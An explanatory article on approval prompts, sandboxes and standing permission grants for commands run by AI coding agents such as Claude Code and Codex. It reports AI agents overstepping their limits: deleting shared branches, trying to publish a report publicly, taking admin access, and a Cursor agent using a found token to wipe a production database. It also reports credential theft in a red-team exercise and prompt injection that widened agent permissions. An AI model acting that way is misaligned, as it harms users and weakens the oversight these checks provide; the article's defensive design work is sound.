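# Approval prompts and permission rules for commands run by AI agents

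## What happens when an agent asks to run a command?

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools. Agents on a computer read files, search the web and, above all, run shell commands, which are typed lines of text that start programs. Developers use agents to write, test and repair software, often leaving them unsupervised for long stretches. The model needs a program called a *harness* to supply its tools, run its commands and return the results. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are both harnesses. Anthropic writes in its glossary that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

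A shell command can delete files or publish private code, so many harnesses show the user an *approval prompt*, a question asking whether the command may run. The user can approve only that command or also give a *standing grant*, a saved permission that lets later commands run without a new prompt. The underlying idea is much older than AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses the word "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, so that a person has a chance to judge whether the access is needed.

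### From request to run

A language model only produces output, so it can't run a command itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a contract between the model and the application that hosts it. The application lists the available tools and the arguments each one takes. The model replies with a structured request, and the application carries it out.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) includes a real exchange. The user has asked for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model replies with a small block of data that names a tool (`shell`), a command (`cat README.md`, which prints the file's contents) and the folder in which to run it. Nothing has happened on the user's computer yet. The harness reads the request, runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model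 replies with a message to the user instead of another request. A single instruction can lead to hundreds of these cycles.

The harness checks permissions after the model requests a command and before the command runs. At that point it has the command's full text and can run the command, refuse it, or pause to ask for approval. If it refuses, it can send the refusal to the model in place of the command's output, and the model continues from there.

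### The parts of a shell command

The shell is the program that reads a command line and starts other programs. GNU's *Simple Commands*, a page from the manual of the widely used shell Bash, defines the basic case as a sequence of words with blanks between them. The first word generally names the command to run, and the rest are its arguments. Programs then give those arguments finer roles of their own. Take `git log --oneline main`, a command for Git, the program with which most developers keep the history of their code:

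| Word | Part | What it does here |
|---|---|---|
| `git` | Program | Starts Git |
| `log` | Subcommand | Selects the job: show the history |
| `--oneline` | Option | Adjusts the job: one line for each change |
| `main` | Argument | Names the object: the branch called "main" |

Long options begin with two hyphens and can carry a value, in the form `--name=value`, as GNU's *Argument Syntax* explains. The subcommand usually matters most for safety. For example, `git push`, unlike `git log`, sends changes to another computer. The shell passes `log` or `push` to Git as an ordinary word, and only Git interprets it as a subcommand. A harness therefore needs some knowledge of Git, or a person who has it, to treat the two commands differently.

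Users can also join several commands in one line, called a *compound command*. For example, `cd app && npm test` changes folder and then runs the tests. A harness has to look at each command in the line.

All this text goes through a single shell tool, which accepts any command. A file-reading tool can only read files, but a shell command can start any program on the machine, normally with the user's own rights. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists build tools, package managers, system utilities and scripts, and adds that Claude can do whatever a user can do from the command line. OpenAI's *Local shell*, a guide for developers who build their own harness, warns that arbitrary shell commands can be dangerous and tells developers to run them in a *sandbox* (limits set by the operating system on the files and network a command can reach) or to add strict lists of what to allow and refuse.

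Even someone who understands every word of a command may not know what it will do. For example, developers run `npm test` many times a day using npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript. According to npm's documentation, this runs whatever command the project's configuration file lists under "test". That could be a harmless script or anything else, and an agent with permission to edit the file can change what the command does even though the text of `npm test` stays the same.

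### The check and the prompt

Suppose a model in Claude Code requests `npm test`, and the session is in Manual mode, the setting in which the harness asks before most actions. Anthropic's documentation for developers gives the order of the check:

1. Hooks run. These are scripts that the user or an employer has installed, and they can refuse the command.
2. A matching deny rule refuses it.
3. A matching ask rule sends it straight to the user.
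4. The permission mode, a setting for the whole session, takes effect. Some modes approve the command at this point; Manual mode passes it on.
5. A matching allow rule lets it run. Claude Code also lets through certain commands that only read.
6. If nothing has settled the matter, the user gets the question.

The harness runs a command that matches an *allow rule* without asking, always prompts for one that matches an *ask rule*, and refuses one that matches a *deny rule*. Anthropic states that deny rules take precedence over ask rules, and ask rules over allow rules, however specific each rule is. If a user denies every command that begins with `aws`, the command-line program for Amazon's cloud, then `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files, stays blocked even if an allow rule names it exactly. This is inconvenient for users who want to refuse everything except one case, but it means that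 a careless allow rule cannot override a deny rule. Deny rules also hold in the mode that skips prompts.

For the first `npm test` in a new project no rule matches, so the prompt appears. It carries the title "Bash command", a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself and the question whether to proceed. The user can choose among four answers:

- "Yes" runs the command this once.
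- "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *" runs it and saves an allow rule. The asterisk stands for any further text, so the rule also covers `npm test` with extra arguments. How far such an answer ought to reach is a design problem in its own right.
- "Yes, and switch to auto mode" runs it and hands later decisions to an *automatic reviewer*, a model that approves or blocks commands in the user's place.
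- "No" refuses it.

When a user refuses a command, they can add a comment, which the model receives as the reason for the refusal and then continues. If the user refuses without a comment in the main conversation, the agent stops until the user writes again.

Fewer people see this prompt now than a year ago. Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14, 2026, and in current versions auto mode is the default for interactive sessions generally, both in the terminal and in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Anyone can still choose manual mode unless their organisation has pinned another mode, and a matching ask rule still brings up a prompt in auto mode.

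OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate settings for Codex. The sandbox mode limits what a command can technically do, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. Under the preset that OpenAI recommends for folders with version control, Codex runs commands inside the working folder without asking, but asks when a command needs the network or has to edit files elsewhere. For example, it would run a test suite that stays inside the project without asking, but would ask first if the suite had to call a web service. Whether Codex asks under this preset depends mainly on what a command tries to access, whereas Claude Code's rules depend mainly on the command's text.

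### Rules and instructions

Harnesses also tell the model about permissions in plain words. Bolin shows that Codex begins each conversation with a message that describes the sandbox and explains when to ask the user for permission. Claude Code users can write standing instructions, such as "never push to the main branch", in a file called CLAUDE.md.

The model may follow written instructions, misread them or lose track of them in a long session. Instructions make a bad request less likely, but they can't block one that the model makes anyway. Anthropic explains in its documentation that instructions shape what Claude tries to do, while Claude Code, not the model, enforces the permission rules. Someone who must approve every push should therefore write an ask rule for pushes as well as an instruction. The rule can still miss some pushes, because it matches the text of the command and a program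 can often be called in more than one form.

### Why an agent would request something harmful

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

*Overeager behaviour* is help that goes beyond what the user would approve. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared remote server, built a pattern to match them and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

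An agent makes an *honest mistake* when it misjudges how far an action's effects reach. For example, it might treat a database that other people depend on as a test copy, or a colleague's branch as its own.

In a *prompt injection*, instructions that an attacker planted in a file, web page or tool output make the agent do the attacker's task instead of the user's.

A *misaligned model* pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in the same post that it did not see this in practice, though it evaluates for misalignment in every model it releases.

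The first two lead to *overreach*, an action beyond what the user asked for or would approve, and they are hard to catch because nothing about them looks hostile. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports two more cases from inside the company. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. When someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing data, it chose a role with full administrative control. Automatic review stopped both. A developer might have a good reason to run either command. They were harmful here because they didn't match the user's request, which can't be seen from the command's text alone.

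One advantage of a permission check here is that it does not need to identify which of the four reasons lies behind a command, because the remedy in all four cases is to block it.

### The two costs

Anthropic's engineers measure their reviewer with two rates that apply to any permission system. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless actions that the system blocks, and the *false negative rate* is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. With approval prompts, a false positive is a prompt about a harmless command, which interrupts the user, who has to read and approve it before returning to their work. A false negative is a harmful command that runs, and the damage can range from a lost scratch file to a wiped production database.

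The extremes are easy to build. A harness that never asks causes no interruptions and stops nothing. A harness that asks about everything lets harm through only when the user approves it, which sounds safe until one considers how people answer their two-hundredth prompt of the day. A harmful command can get past a prompt-based system in two ways: either the harness does not ask, or it asks and the user says yes. If the harness asks about a share *a* of harmful commands, and the user refuses a share *c* of those, then the false negative rate is

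1 − *a* × *c*.

If a harness asks about 60% of harmful commands and an attentive user refuses 90% of those, 46% of the harmful commands run (these numbers are invented). Now suppose the harness asks about every harmful command and many harmless ones, and the user becomes less attentive and refuses only 50% of the harmful ones. This decline is called *approval fatigue*. Then 50% of the harmful commands run, and the user has to answer more prompts. Whether the refusal rate *c* really falls like that is an empirical question, but the formula shows why more prompts don't necessarily mean more safety.

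The classic advice for limiting the damage is *least privilege*, which means granting no more than the task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder put it forward in 1975 for programs and users in general. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) restates it for agents, whose permissions should cover the minimum for the current task and change as the task does. A permission granted for a bug fix would therefore have to lapse, or at least shrink, when the agent moved on to another task.

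In practice, agents and automated workflows often have more privileges than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites earlier work that found excess privileges in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub. It also cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases where a less privileged one would have been enough. Broad permissions persist because they help agents finish their work, but an injected instruction can exploit the unused ones.

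The principle is hard to apply to a shell. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes several levels at which a designer can withhold privilege, including which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool at all, and which arguments the tool may receive. Hiding tools achieves little when the only tool left is a shell, so the limits have to apply to individual commands and their arguments, or to what a running command can reach. The paper also says designers should judge any such mechanism by the attacks it prevents and by the two problems described above, false denials and the burden on users.

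## Which commands need approval at all?

A prompt is worth the interruption only if the user might reasonably say no. Harnesses therefore let many commands run without approval, even before the user has saved any rules. Some only read data, some change files that the user can restore, and some run inside a sandbox that prevents most of the harm they could cause.

### Commands that only read

Claude Code has a built-in list of commands that it treats as read-only. They include `ls` (list files), `cat` (print a file), `grep` (search text) and the `git` commands that only display information. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, these run without a prompt in every mode. Users can't edit the list, but they can write an ask or deny rule for any command on it.

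Approval rules need to consider a command's options as well as the program's name, because one option can turn a reading program into a destructive one. `find` searches for files, but with the option `-delete` it removes every file it finds. Asterisks can also add options in a less obvious way, because the shell replaces `*.ts` with the names of all matching files before the program starts, and a file's name can look like an option. Claude Code runs `ls *.ts` without asking, since `ls` only reads, whatever its options, but it prompts when an unquoted asterisk appears with `find`, `sort`, `sed` or `git`. It also prompts for any line that combines `cd` with `git`. Many of these prompts must be false alarms.

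VS Code also runs common read-only commands by default and asks before running risky ones such as `rm` and `del`, which delete files. However, Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* warns that in sessions using the Copilot harness, the software can approve a read-only command before it checks the user's rules, so the command may run without a prompt even if a rule requires approval for it. Codex has a strict policy called `untrusted`, under which it runs only known-safe read-only commands without asking. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says this policy requires approval even for Git commands with options that override Git's configuration, because these can start other programs.

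Reading can still do harm. If an agent prints a private key, the key enters the conversation, and a later command could send it somewhere else. Claude Code's auto mode has a small safeguard against this. The first time the agent uses a file tool to read outside the project, the user sees a prompt and can allow such reads from then on or block them in every later session.

### Edits inside the project

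Git stores every committed version of a project's files, so a user who dislikes an agent's edit can compare it with the last commit and restore the earlier version. Codex therefore checks whether the folder it starts in is under version control. If it isn't, Codex recommends read-only access instead of the preset that lets the agent work there without asking for approval.

Claude Code's "accept edits" mode skips the prompts that Manual mode shows for edits and simple file commands in the working folder, including `mv`, `cp` and `rm`. Anthropic recommends this mode to users who would rather review the finished change than approve each step. Auto mode also allows ordinary edits in the working folder without sending them to the automatic reviewer.

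Git can only restore what someone has committed, though. Codex's test looks only at the folder, so it doesn't detect uncommitted work that an agent could overwrite. In auto mode, Claude Code itself runs `git status` before a command that would discard uncommitted work, and shows the reviewer whether there is any.

Some files inside a project also need more protection than the rest, because they determine what runs later. Git, for example, automatically runs scripts called *hooks* at certain moments, such as before a commit. An agent that can write to the hooks folder can get a program to run later, outside the check. Codex therefore keeps the `.git` folder and its own `.codex` folder read-only, even where the agent can edit everything else. Claude Code protects a longer list of paths, including the shell's startup files and its own settings, and an allow rule in a settings file can't pre-approve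 writes to them. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests such systems by attacking them, lists blocking writes to configuration files, wherever they are, as a mandatory control.

### Commands in a sandbox

Neither a read-only list nor free edits help much with `npm test`, which can run anything that the project's configuration file names. A sandbox can help, because the operating system applies the limits to the running program, whatever its command line looked like. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes how this works in Claude Code:

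1. **Start.** Claude Code starts the command through a facility of the operating system, Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux. Every program that the command starts has the same limits.
2. **Files.** The command can write to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. It can read almost the whole computer. This includes the folders where developers keep their login keys, unless the user blocks them.
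3. **Network.** All traffic passes through a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy begins with no approved domains, so the first request to a new one brings up a prompt. In auto mode the agent instead names the domains it needs along with the command, and the reviewer judges both together.
4. **Going outside.** If the limits make a command fail, the model sees the failure and may ask to run it again without the sandbox. This second request goes through the ordinary permission check, so in Manual mode the user gets a prompt unless an allow rule already covers the command. A strict setting removes the option altogether.

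Users can choose the sandbox's *auto-allow* mode, in which sandboxed commands run without approval prompts, or its regular mode, which has the same limits but keeps the prompts.

The file and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that without network limits, a compromised agent could send out the user's login keys, and without file limits, it could tamper with system files to regain network access.

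These limits can stop attacks that approval can't, as an internal exercise at Anthropic shows. In February 2026, a researcher tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine work, but whose setup steps included reading the user's cloud credentials and sending them to an outside server. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a model had nothing suspicious to notice, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and the network would have stopped the theft. The default file limits leave the credentials readable, but the network limit would at least have triggered a prompt about an unfamiliar server.

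Approving a domain can also allow more than the user expects. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had to be able to reach Anthropic's servers. Someone outside the company showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload the user's documents through that approved domain to the attacker's Anthropic account, even though the sandbox worked as designed. Anthropic now says that approving a domain grants the agent every function it can reach there, and Cowork's proxy accepts only requests that carry the session's own credentials.

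### How many prompts does a sandbox remove?

Two companies have published figures on sandboxing from their own products. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts in its internal use of Claude Code by 84%. In February 2026 *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) reported that sandboxed agents in the code editor Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. When Cursor's sandboxed agents do ask for approval, they most often ask for internet access.

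The two numbers measure different things. Anthropic counted prompts among its own staff, while Cursor counted how often agents stopped, without defining a stop. About a third of requests on supported platforms ran in Cursor's sandbox at the time. If users who had the sandbox on did different work from the others, that could account for some of the 40%.

Neither figure measures harm. In the formula for the share of harmful commands that get through, 1 − *a* × *c*, a sandbox lowers *a*, the share that bring up a prompt, so more of them run. Sandboxing assumes that a harmful command can do much less damage inside the sandbox. That seems likely for a command that tries to leak a file, and less so for one that wrecks the project folder, where the sandbox allows writing. The prompts that disappeared probably stopped few harmful commands, since Anthropic's logs showed that users approved about 93%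 of them.

Sandboxes also cause failures. Cursor's engineers found that agents kept repeating a blocked command without asking for more access. Agents recovered much better after the engineers changed the output to show which limit had blocked the command and sometimes advise the agent to request permission.

### Codex, Claude Code and VS Code in late 2026

The three products have quite different default settings. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a lecture from September 2026, lists "the sandbox is on by default" among common misunderstandings. The sandbox is on by default in Codex but not in Claude Code.

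| | Codex | Claude Code | VS Code with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting setting | Default Permissions | Auto mode | Manual permissions |
| Sandbox | On | Off until the user turns it on | In preview; the user can switch it on for a session |
| Runs without a prompt | Reading, editing and routine commands in the project | Reading and editing in the project, plus whatever the automatic reviewer approves | Common read-only commands, plus whatever the user's rules approve |
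| Asks the user about | Internet access and anything outside the project | Deleting critical folders, and commands that match an ask rule | Other commands |

A developer who moves from Codex to Claude Code therefore swaps a limit on what commands can reach for a model's judgement. Claude Code can combine the two, but the user has to turn the sandbox on. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. Administrators can change this so that Claude Code won't start without the sandbox.

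### What the sandbox leaves out

All three sandboxes are designed mainly for commands. In Claude Code, the agent's file-reading and editing tools follow the permission rules instead. When the agent controls the screen with mouse and keyboard, it works on the user's real desktop, and a separate prompt controls access to each application. Anthropic says the command sandbox alone is therefore not enough for fully unattended runs, which need a container or virtual machine around the whole agent. Microsoft likewise tells users to rely on tool and web approvals for whatever its sandbox doesn't cover.

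Agents also use *connectors*, tools that act on an outside service such as a calendar or a database. A connector that deletes a record does so on someone else's computer, where a sandbox on the user's machine has no effect. Codex always asks for approval before a connector call that the tool's maker has marked as destructive, but a destructive call that the maker hasn't marked may run without approval.

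Some ordinary programs don't work in a sandbox. Docker, which developers use to run software in containers, is incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic suggests excluding it. Excluded commands run outside the sandbox and go through the ordinary permission check.

### Actions that should always ask

Designers require approval for a few actions no matter how much the user has pre-approved. These are actions that the user can't easily undo, that reach other people, or that weaken the checks themselves.

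*Irreversible deletion* is the clearest case. In Claude Code, no allow rule can approve an `rm` command aimed at a critical path, such as the whole disk, the user's home folder or the working folder, and auto mode doesn't normally leave these commands to the reviewer. The user gets a prompt with a two-minute countdown, and if nobody answers, Claude Code refuses the command and tells the agent what to do instead. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses immediately until the user writes again. The timeout lets "always ask" work sensibly when nobody is at the keyboard. The protection covers only `rm` and `rmdir` and can miss some forms of them. Users can also switch off the prompt in the mode that skips all other prompts.

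Tools treat *publishing* less uniformly. Sending code to a shared server with `git push` needs the network, so Codex asks first under its default preset. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent push to any branch of the project's own repository, including the main one, but its reviewer by default blocks force pushes, which can overwrite other people's work. A developer working alone may be happy with this, but an ask rule for pushes seems necessary on a team where a push to the main branch starts a release.

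*Production systems* are the live services that customers use. In auto mode, the reviewer by default blocks releases to production, changes to production databases and commands that tear down cloud infrastructure. It refuses these actions without prompting the user, who can then authorise one by naming it specifically. For example, "You can force-push" doesn't clear a blocked force push unless the user also names the branch.

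*Changes to the agent's own permissions* should require approval because a single approved edit could remove all later prompts. The protected paths described above help prevent this, as does the reviewer when it blocks an agent from launching another agent with its checks switched off.

### A worked policy: PegasusAI Studio

These principles are easier to judge in a complete policy. Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026), in *Pegasus AI Studio*, describe a web platform where scientists use AI agents to build and run large computations, called workflows, on shared computers. The agents run under the scientist's own identity, so the computing centre records anything an agent submits as the scientist's work. By default the platform handles actions like this:

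| Action | Prompt? |
|---|---|
| Read logs, run events and documentation | No |
| Edit files in the user's workflow and data folders | No |
| Write anywhere else in the user's home folder | Always |
| Run routine shell commands | Yes, but the user can turn this off |
| Submit a workflow | Always, even with shell prompts turned off |

Thareja and colleagues added the third and last rules after trying the system out. A write elsewhere in the home folder could change a shell startup file or the agent's own configuration, and with it the agent's permissions. They don't say why the system asks about submissions, but the design suggests it is because submitted work leaves the user's own space and starts to use shared machines in the user's name. Asking at that point is also efficient, because one submission can start hundreds of jobs. One analysis of gravitational waves ran 350 jobs.

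In one case, the agent was rebuilding the software behind the first image of a black hole. Two runs failed because some of the packaged software was missing. The agent read the logs, explained the fault, rebuilt the packages with the user's approval and resubmitted the workflow. All 55 jobs succeeded less than an hour after the first failure, and the user had typed only two messages. That suggests fixed checkpoints needn't slow this kind of work much, although the paper doesn't count approvals or compare the policy with a looser one.

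The platform also has a procedure for gathering evidence that could justify relaxing its rules. After a failed run, it records whether the user asked the agent for help and whether the next run succeeded, then asks the user if the suggestion fixed the problem. Thareja and colleagues would want such evidence before letting an agent resubmit a repaired workflow unattended. They had not yet collected any answers, and the users so far were mostly the developers and their collaborators.

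### A deleted production database

On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software car rental businesses use for reservations and payments. This also erased the backups stored with the database. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the deletion took nine seconds. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

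According to a summary on bubbles.town, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when a login failed because the credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for a token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Someone had created the token to manage web domains, but it also worked for deleting production storage. Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advises some caution about the details, since part of the story is the chatbot's own report, and adds that the company eventually got its data back.

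The deletion request went through without a confirmation step. An always-ask rule for destroying production data should have applied, but a rule that only matches `rm` would have missed this deletion, because the agent deleted the volume through a request to Railway's servers. Claude Code's current reviewer has a broader rule that covers this case by blocking the deletion of stored data that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name.

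A sandbox with the network closed would also have asked for approval before a shell command contacted Railway, unless the user had already approved Railway's address for a harmless task such as adding a domain. Letting the agent read files without approval also contributed, since an agent can find a credential that nobody meant to give it. Least privilege at Railway's end would have been the most dependable protection, because a token that could only manage domains could not have deleted anything, with or without an approval prompt.

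## What should "don't ask again" allow?

PocketOS lost its database through a token that allowed far more than the job it was created for. A standing grant can also allow too much. The user gives it while looking at one command, usually a harmless one, and the harness then applies it to commands the user hasn't seen. A grant's *scope* is which commands it covers, where, and for how long. A user who wants to get back to work is unlikely to think through the scope at the prompt, so the designer decides much of it by choosing which answers to offer and what the harness saves.

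### From one run to every command

A harness that asks about `npm test` could offer any of these scopes, from the narrowest to the widest:

| Scope | Saved rule | What later runs without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| This run only | None | Nothing |
| This exact command | `npm test` | `npm test`, word for word |
| This subcommand with any arguments | `npm test *` | `npm test`, with or without options and file names |
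| This program | `npm *` | Everything npm can do, including installing and publishing packages |
| Any command | `*` | Everything the shell can run |

An *exact-match rule* covers one command, word for word. A *prefix rule* covers every command that begins with given words. Prefix rules vary widely in scope, since `npm *` covers every `npm` command and `npm test *` covers only those that begin with `npm test`. Users can also combine rules to get scopes in between. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*, a guide to its terminal agent Copilot CLI, shows how to allow every `git` command except `git push`.

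One-time approval can be very narrow. If Codex's automatic reviewer refuses an action that the user wants, the user can approve that exact action for one retry, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. The reviewer takes this approval into account when it checks the retry, but may still refuse it.

To offer the subcommand scope, a harness has to know how many words make up the subcommand. `git commit` needs two, but `npm run build` needs three, because `npm run` only means "run one of this project's scripts". *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agent systems, describes how the OpenCode harness uses a table, generated by a language model, that lists how many words to keep for each of about 130 commands. When a user always allows a commit, OpenCode saves `git commit *`. If the table kept only two words for `npm run`, a user who always allowed a build would also allow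 every other script in the project, perhaps including one that releases a new version to customers.

### Twelve npm commands

Suppose the user has approved `npm test` and the agent goes on to run twelve more commands:

- `npm test`, five times
- `npm test` with extra options, three times, for example to run a single test file
- `npm run build`, twice
- `npm install` with the name of a new package, once
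- `npm publish`, once

The number of further prompts depends on what the harness saved after the first approval:

| Saved rule | Prompts | Commands that run without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | None |
| `npm test` | 7 | The five plain test runs |
| `npm test *` | 4 | All eight test runs |
| `npm *` | 0 | All twelve, including the install and the publication |

The user might reasonably refuse two of the twelve commands. `npm install` adds other people's code to the project, and `npm publish` uploads the project's own package to a registry, where others may download it before anyone can withdraw it. Under the exact-match rule, five of the seven prompts are about routine work. The rule `npm test *` removes three of those and still prompts the user about both risky commands. The broader rule `npm *` removes only four more prompts, but these include the ones for `npm install` and `npm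 publish`, so even an attentive user has no chance to refuse them.

The mix of commands is invented, and a different mix would change the result. If an agent always ran exactly `npm test`, the prefix rule would save no prompts.

The counts also assume that the user answers each later prompt with a plain yes or no. Someone who starts with `npm test *` and chooses "don't ask again" at the subcommand scope every time would see three prompts instead of four, because the second build would run without one. By the end, the agent would have standing permission to test, build, install and publish. Each answer was fairly narrow, but together they allow nearly everything this agent tried to do with npm, and it could publish again without a prompt.

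Even the exact-match rule fixes only the text of the command. The agent may edit the script behind `npm test`, so the five plain test runs could do five different things. A harness could save a fingerprint of the script's definition with the grant and prompt again whenever the definition changed. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) mentions this kind of fingerprint for a project's hooks and notes the unsolved problem that it covers the configuration naming the scripts but not the scripts themselves. The problem would be worse for tests, since writing tests and the code they run is an ordinary part of the agent's job. A lasting grant for `npm test` therefore lets the agent run code it wrote itself.

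### How long, where and for whom

A grant can last for one session or until someone removes it. In Claude Code, when a user chooses not to be asked again, the approval is permanent for a shell command but ends with the session for file edits. VS Code lets the user choose between the session and "always" for the same command.

Ending a grant with the session is convenient, but a session may cover several tasks. A developer might fix a bug, tidy the documentation and prepare a release in one session, and a grant made for the bug fix would still apply during the release. To end the grant with the task, the harness would have to detect when the user had moved on to something else, which is much harder than detecting a closed window.

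The four products also differ in where a lasting approval applies. Claude Code saves a command approval for the current Git repository, including sessions that start in one of its subfolders. Copilot CLI does the same, or uses the working folder if there is no repository. OpenAI's *Rules* says that when a user adds a command to the allow list in the terminal, Codex writes the rule to a file in the user's home folder. The rule then applies to every project. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) found that Codex still applies the approved prefix in other projects but doesn't keep the task, project or reason behind the approval.

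The scope of a saved rule could matter a great deal for `npm test`. Suppose a developer saves the rule while working on their own project, then downloads a stranger's project to try it. The command is the same, but it now runs the stranger's script. Limiting the rule to one repository would bring the prompt back.

For other commands, a grant across all projects is convenient and adds little risk. For example, `gh pr view` displays a proposed code change from GitHub and works in much the same way in any folder. Without a grant across projects, someone who works on many small repositories would have to approve it in each one. A sensible default would probably depend on whether the project determines what the command does, as it does for `npm test`.

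Teams and employers can set rules for many people at once. In Claude Code, a team can put allow rules in a settings file inside the repository, and they apply to everyone who works on the project. This means anyone who can change the repository can add an allow rule for everyone else. Claude Code therefore ignores the file's allow rules until the user accepts a dialog that lists them and asks whether to trust the folder. It applies the file's ask and deny rules immediately, because these only restrict the agent. Codex likewise loads a project's rules only if the user has trusted that project's configuration.

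Claude Code stores a user's own saved approvals in a file inside the repository. It normally applies them without first requiring the user to trust the folder. But if someone has committed the file to version control, Claude Code treats the approvals as the repository's and applies them only after the user trusts the folder.

An organisation can set stronger limits. Claude Code administrators can write permission rules that no user or project can override, and they can use one setting to disable all other permission rules. Codex administrators can enforce restrictive rules. In VS Code, an organisation can require manual approval for a particular tool, which removes the automatic approval option from that tool's prompt.

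The agent must not be able to write to the place where the harness stores grants. Otherwise it could save itself a rule that no user had seen. Joshi requires this protection in every permission mode and describes a test for it, which is to try writing to the grant file with the agent's file tools and from a sandboxed command, and check that every attempt fails. Joshi built and personally tested the design in a single desktop harness, Crewroom, so this is one builder's experience, though the principle is hard to dispute.

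### What four products save

The four products give quite different answers to the same question:

| | Claude Code | Codex | VS Code with Copilot | Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a lasting answer covers | A prefix, such as `npm test *` | A prefix that Codex proposes | A suggested prefix or the exact command | The shell command or tool in the prompt |
| Where it applies | This repository | All the user's projects | All the user's projects on that machine | This repository |
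| Shorter choices for a command | Once | Once or this session | Once or this session | Once or this session |
| How to withdraw it | `/permissions` | Edit the rules file | "Manage Tool Approval" or "Reset Tool Confirmations" | `/reset-allowed-tools` |

Microsoft makes "Allow Once" the default button in VS Code, so users have to open a menu to give standing approval. That seems a good choice, because a hurried click approves only the command on the screen. VS Code also limits each standing approval to the machine where the agent runs. If an agent works on a remote computer, choosing "Always Allow" doesn't change the settings on the user's own computer.

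Anthropic explains that Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the answer would allow. Otherwise, the user can approve the command once or write a rule by hand, which takes more effort and requires the user to spell out the rule's scope. Joshi similarly proposes that the harness should display what a grant covers before saving it. On a phone, where the user can't read the full description of the scope, Joshi proposes that "always allow" should count as a single approval.

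When a user chooses "don't ask again" for a compound command, the harness has to decide what the approval covers. If it saves `git status && npm test` as one rule, the rule won't cover `npm test` run by itself. Claude Code instead saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval. Here it saves one rule, for `npm test`, because `git status` is read-only and needs no approval. That rule then applies to `npm test` whatever comes before it on the line.

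Claude Code saves at most five rules from one such answer. The limit is sensible, but five lasting rules are still a lot for a user to check before a single keypress, particularly when each also covers further arguments. The display rule guarantees that the prompt shows them all, though some users will probably read only the first.

In Codex, the agent can propose the prefix. *feat: include available decisions in command approval requests*, a change to Codex's source code, lists the ways to approve a command: accept it once, accept it for the session, or accept it and save the proposed rule. OpenAI tells users to review the proposed prefix carefully before accepting it. Another change, *fix(core) Request Rule guidance tweak (#10598)*, contains instructions for the model to choose a prefix that would cover similar requests later, rarely propose the entire command, avoid very broad prefixes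 such as `python3`, and never propose a prefix for a destructive command.

The model may not follow these instructions. It also has conflicting roles, since it both requests commands and drafts the permission that will cover them. *From Approval to Abuse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that untrusted text in a repository can lead an agent to request a wider permission than its task needs. A cautious designer would have the harness work out the scope from the command, or at least check the model's proposal against a list of prefixes that are too broad.

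In Codex, a command that matches an allow rule skips the prompt and also runs outside the sandbox, where it can reach any file or server the user can. In Claude Code, an allow rule lets the command run without a prompt, but the sandbox is a separate layer that the user may or may not have turned on. The same rule can therefore grant much more access in Codex.

On the other hand, Codex users need fewer grants. Under Codex's default preset with no saved rules, any of the twelve npm commands that run tests or builds and stay inside the project would run in the sandbox without a prompt. Codex would prompt only for the install and the publication, which normally need the network and are the two commands that deserve attention. None of the saved rules in the example does as well. The risk comes if the user answers either prompt with a lasting grant.

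### Exact match or prefix?

An exact-match rule permits only command text that the user has already seen. A prefix rule also covers arguments that nobody has written yet, and some of them may change what the program does. Claude Code guards against this for `find`. A general rule can't approve a `find` command that deletes files, but a user can write an exact rule for a specific deletion, such as `find build -type f -delete`. With exact match, the agent also doesn't propose the rule, so text planted in what the agent reads can't widen the rule after the command has been chosen.

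The main drawback of exact rules is more prompts, and sometimes they are nearly useless. Every Git commit has its own message, so a rule for one complete commit command would almost never match again. The user would be asked about every commit, and the settings file would fill with unused rules. An agent that runs one test file after another would cause the same problem.

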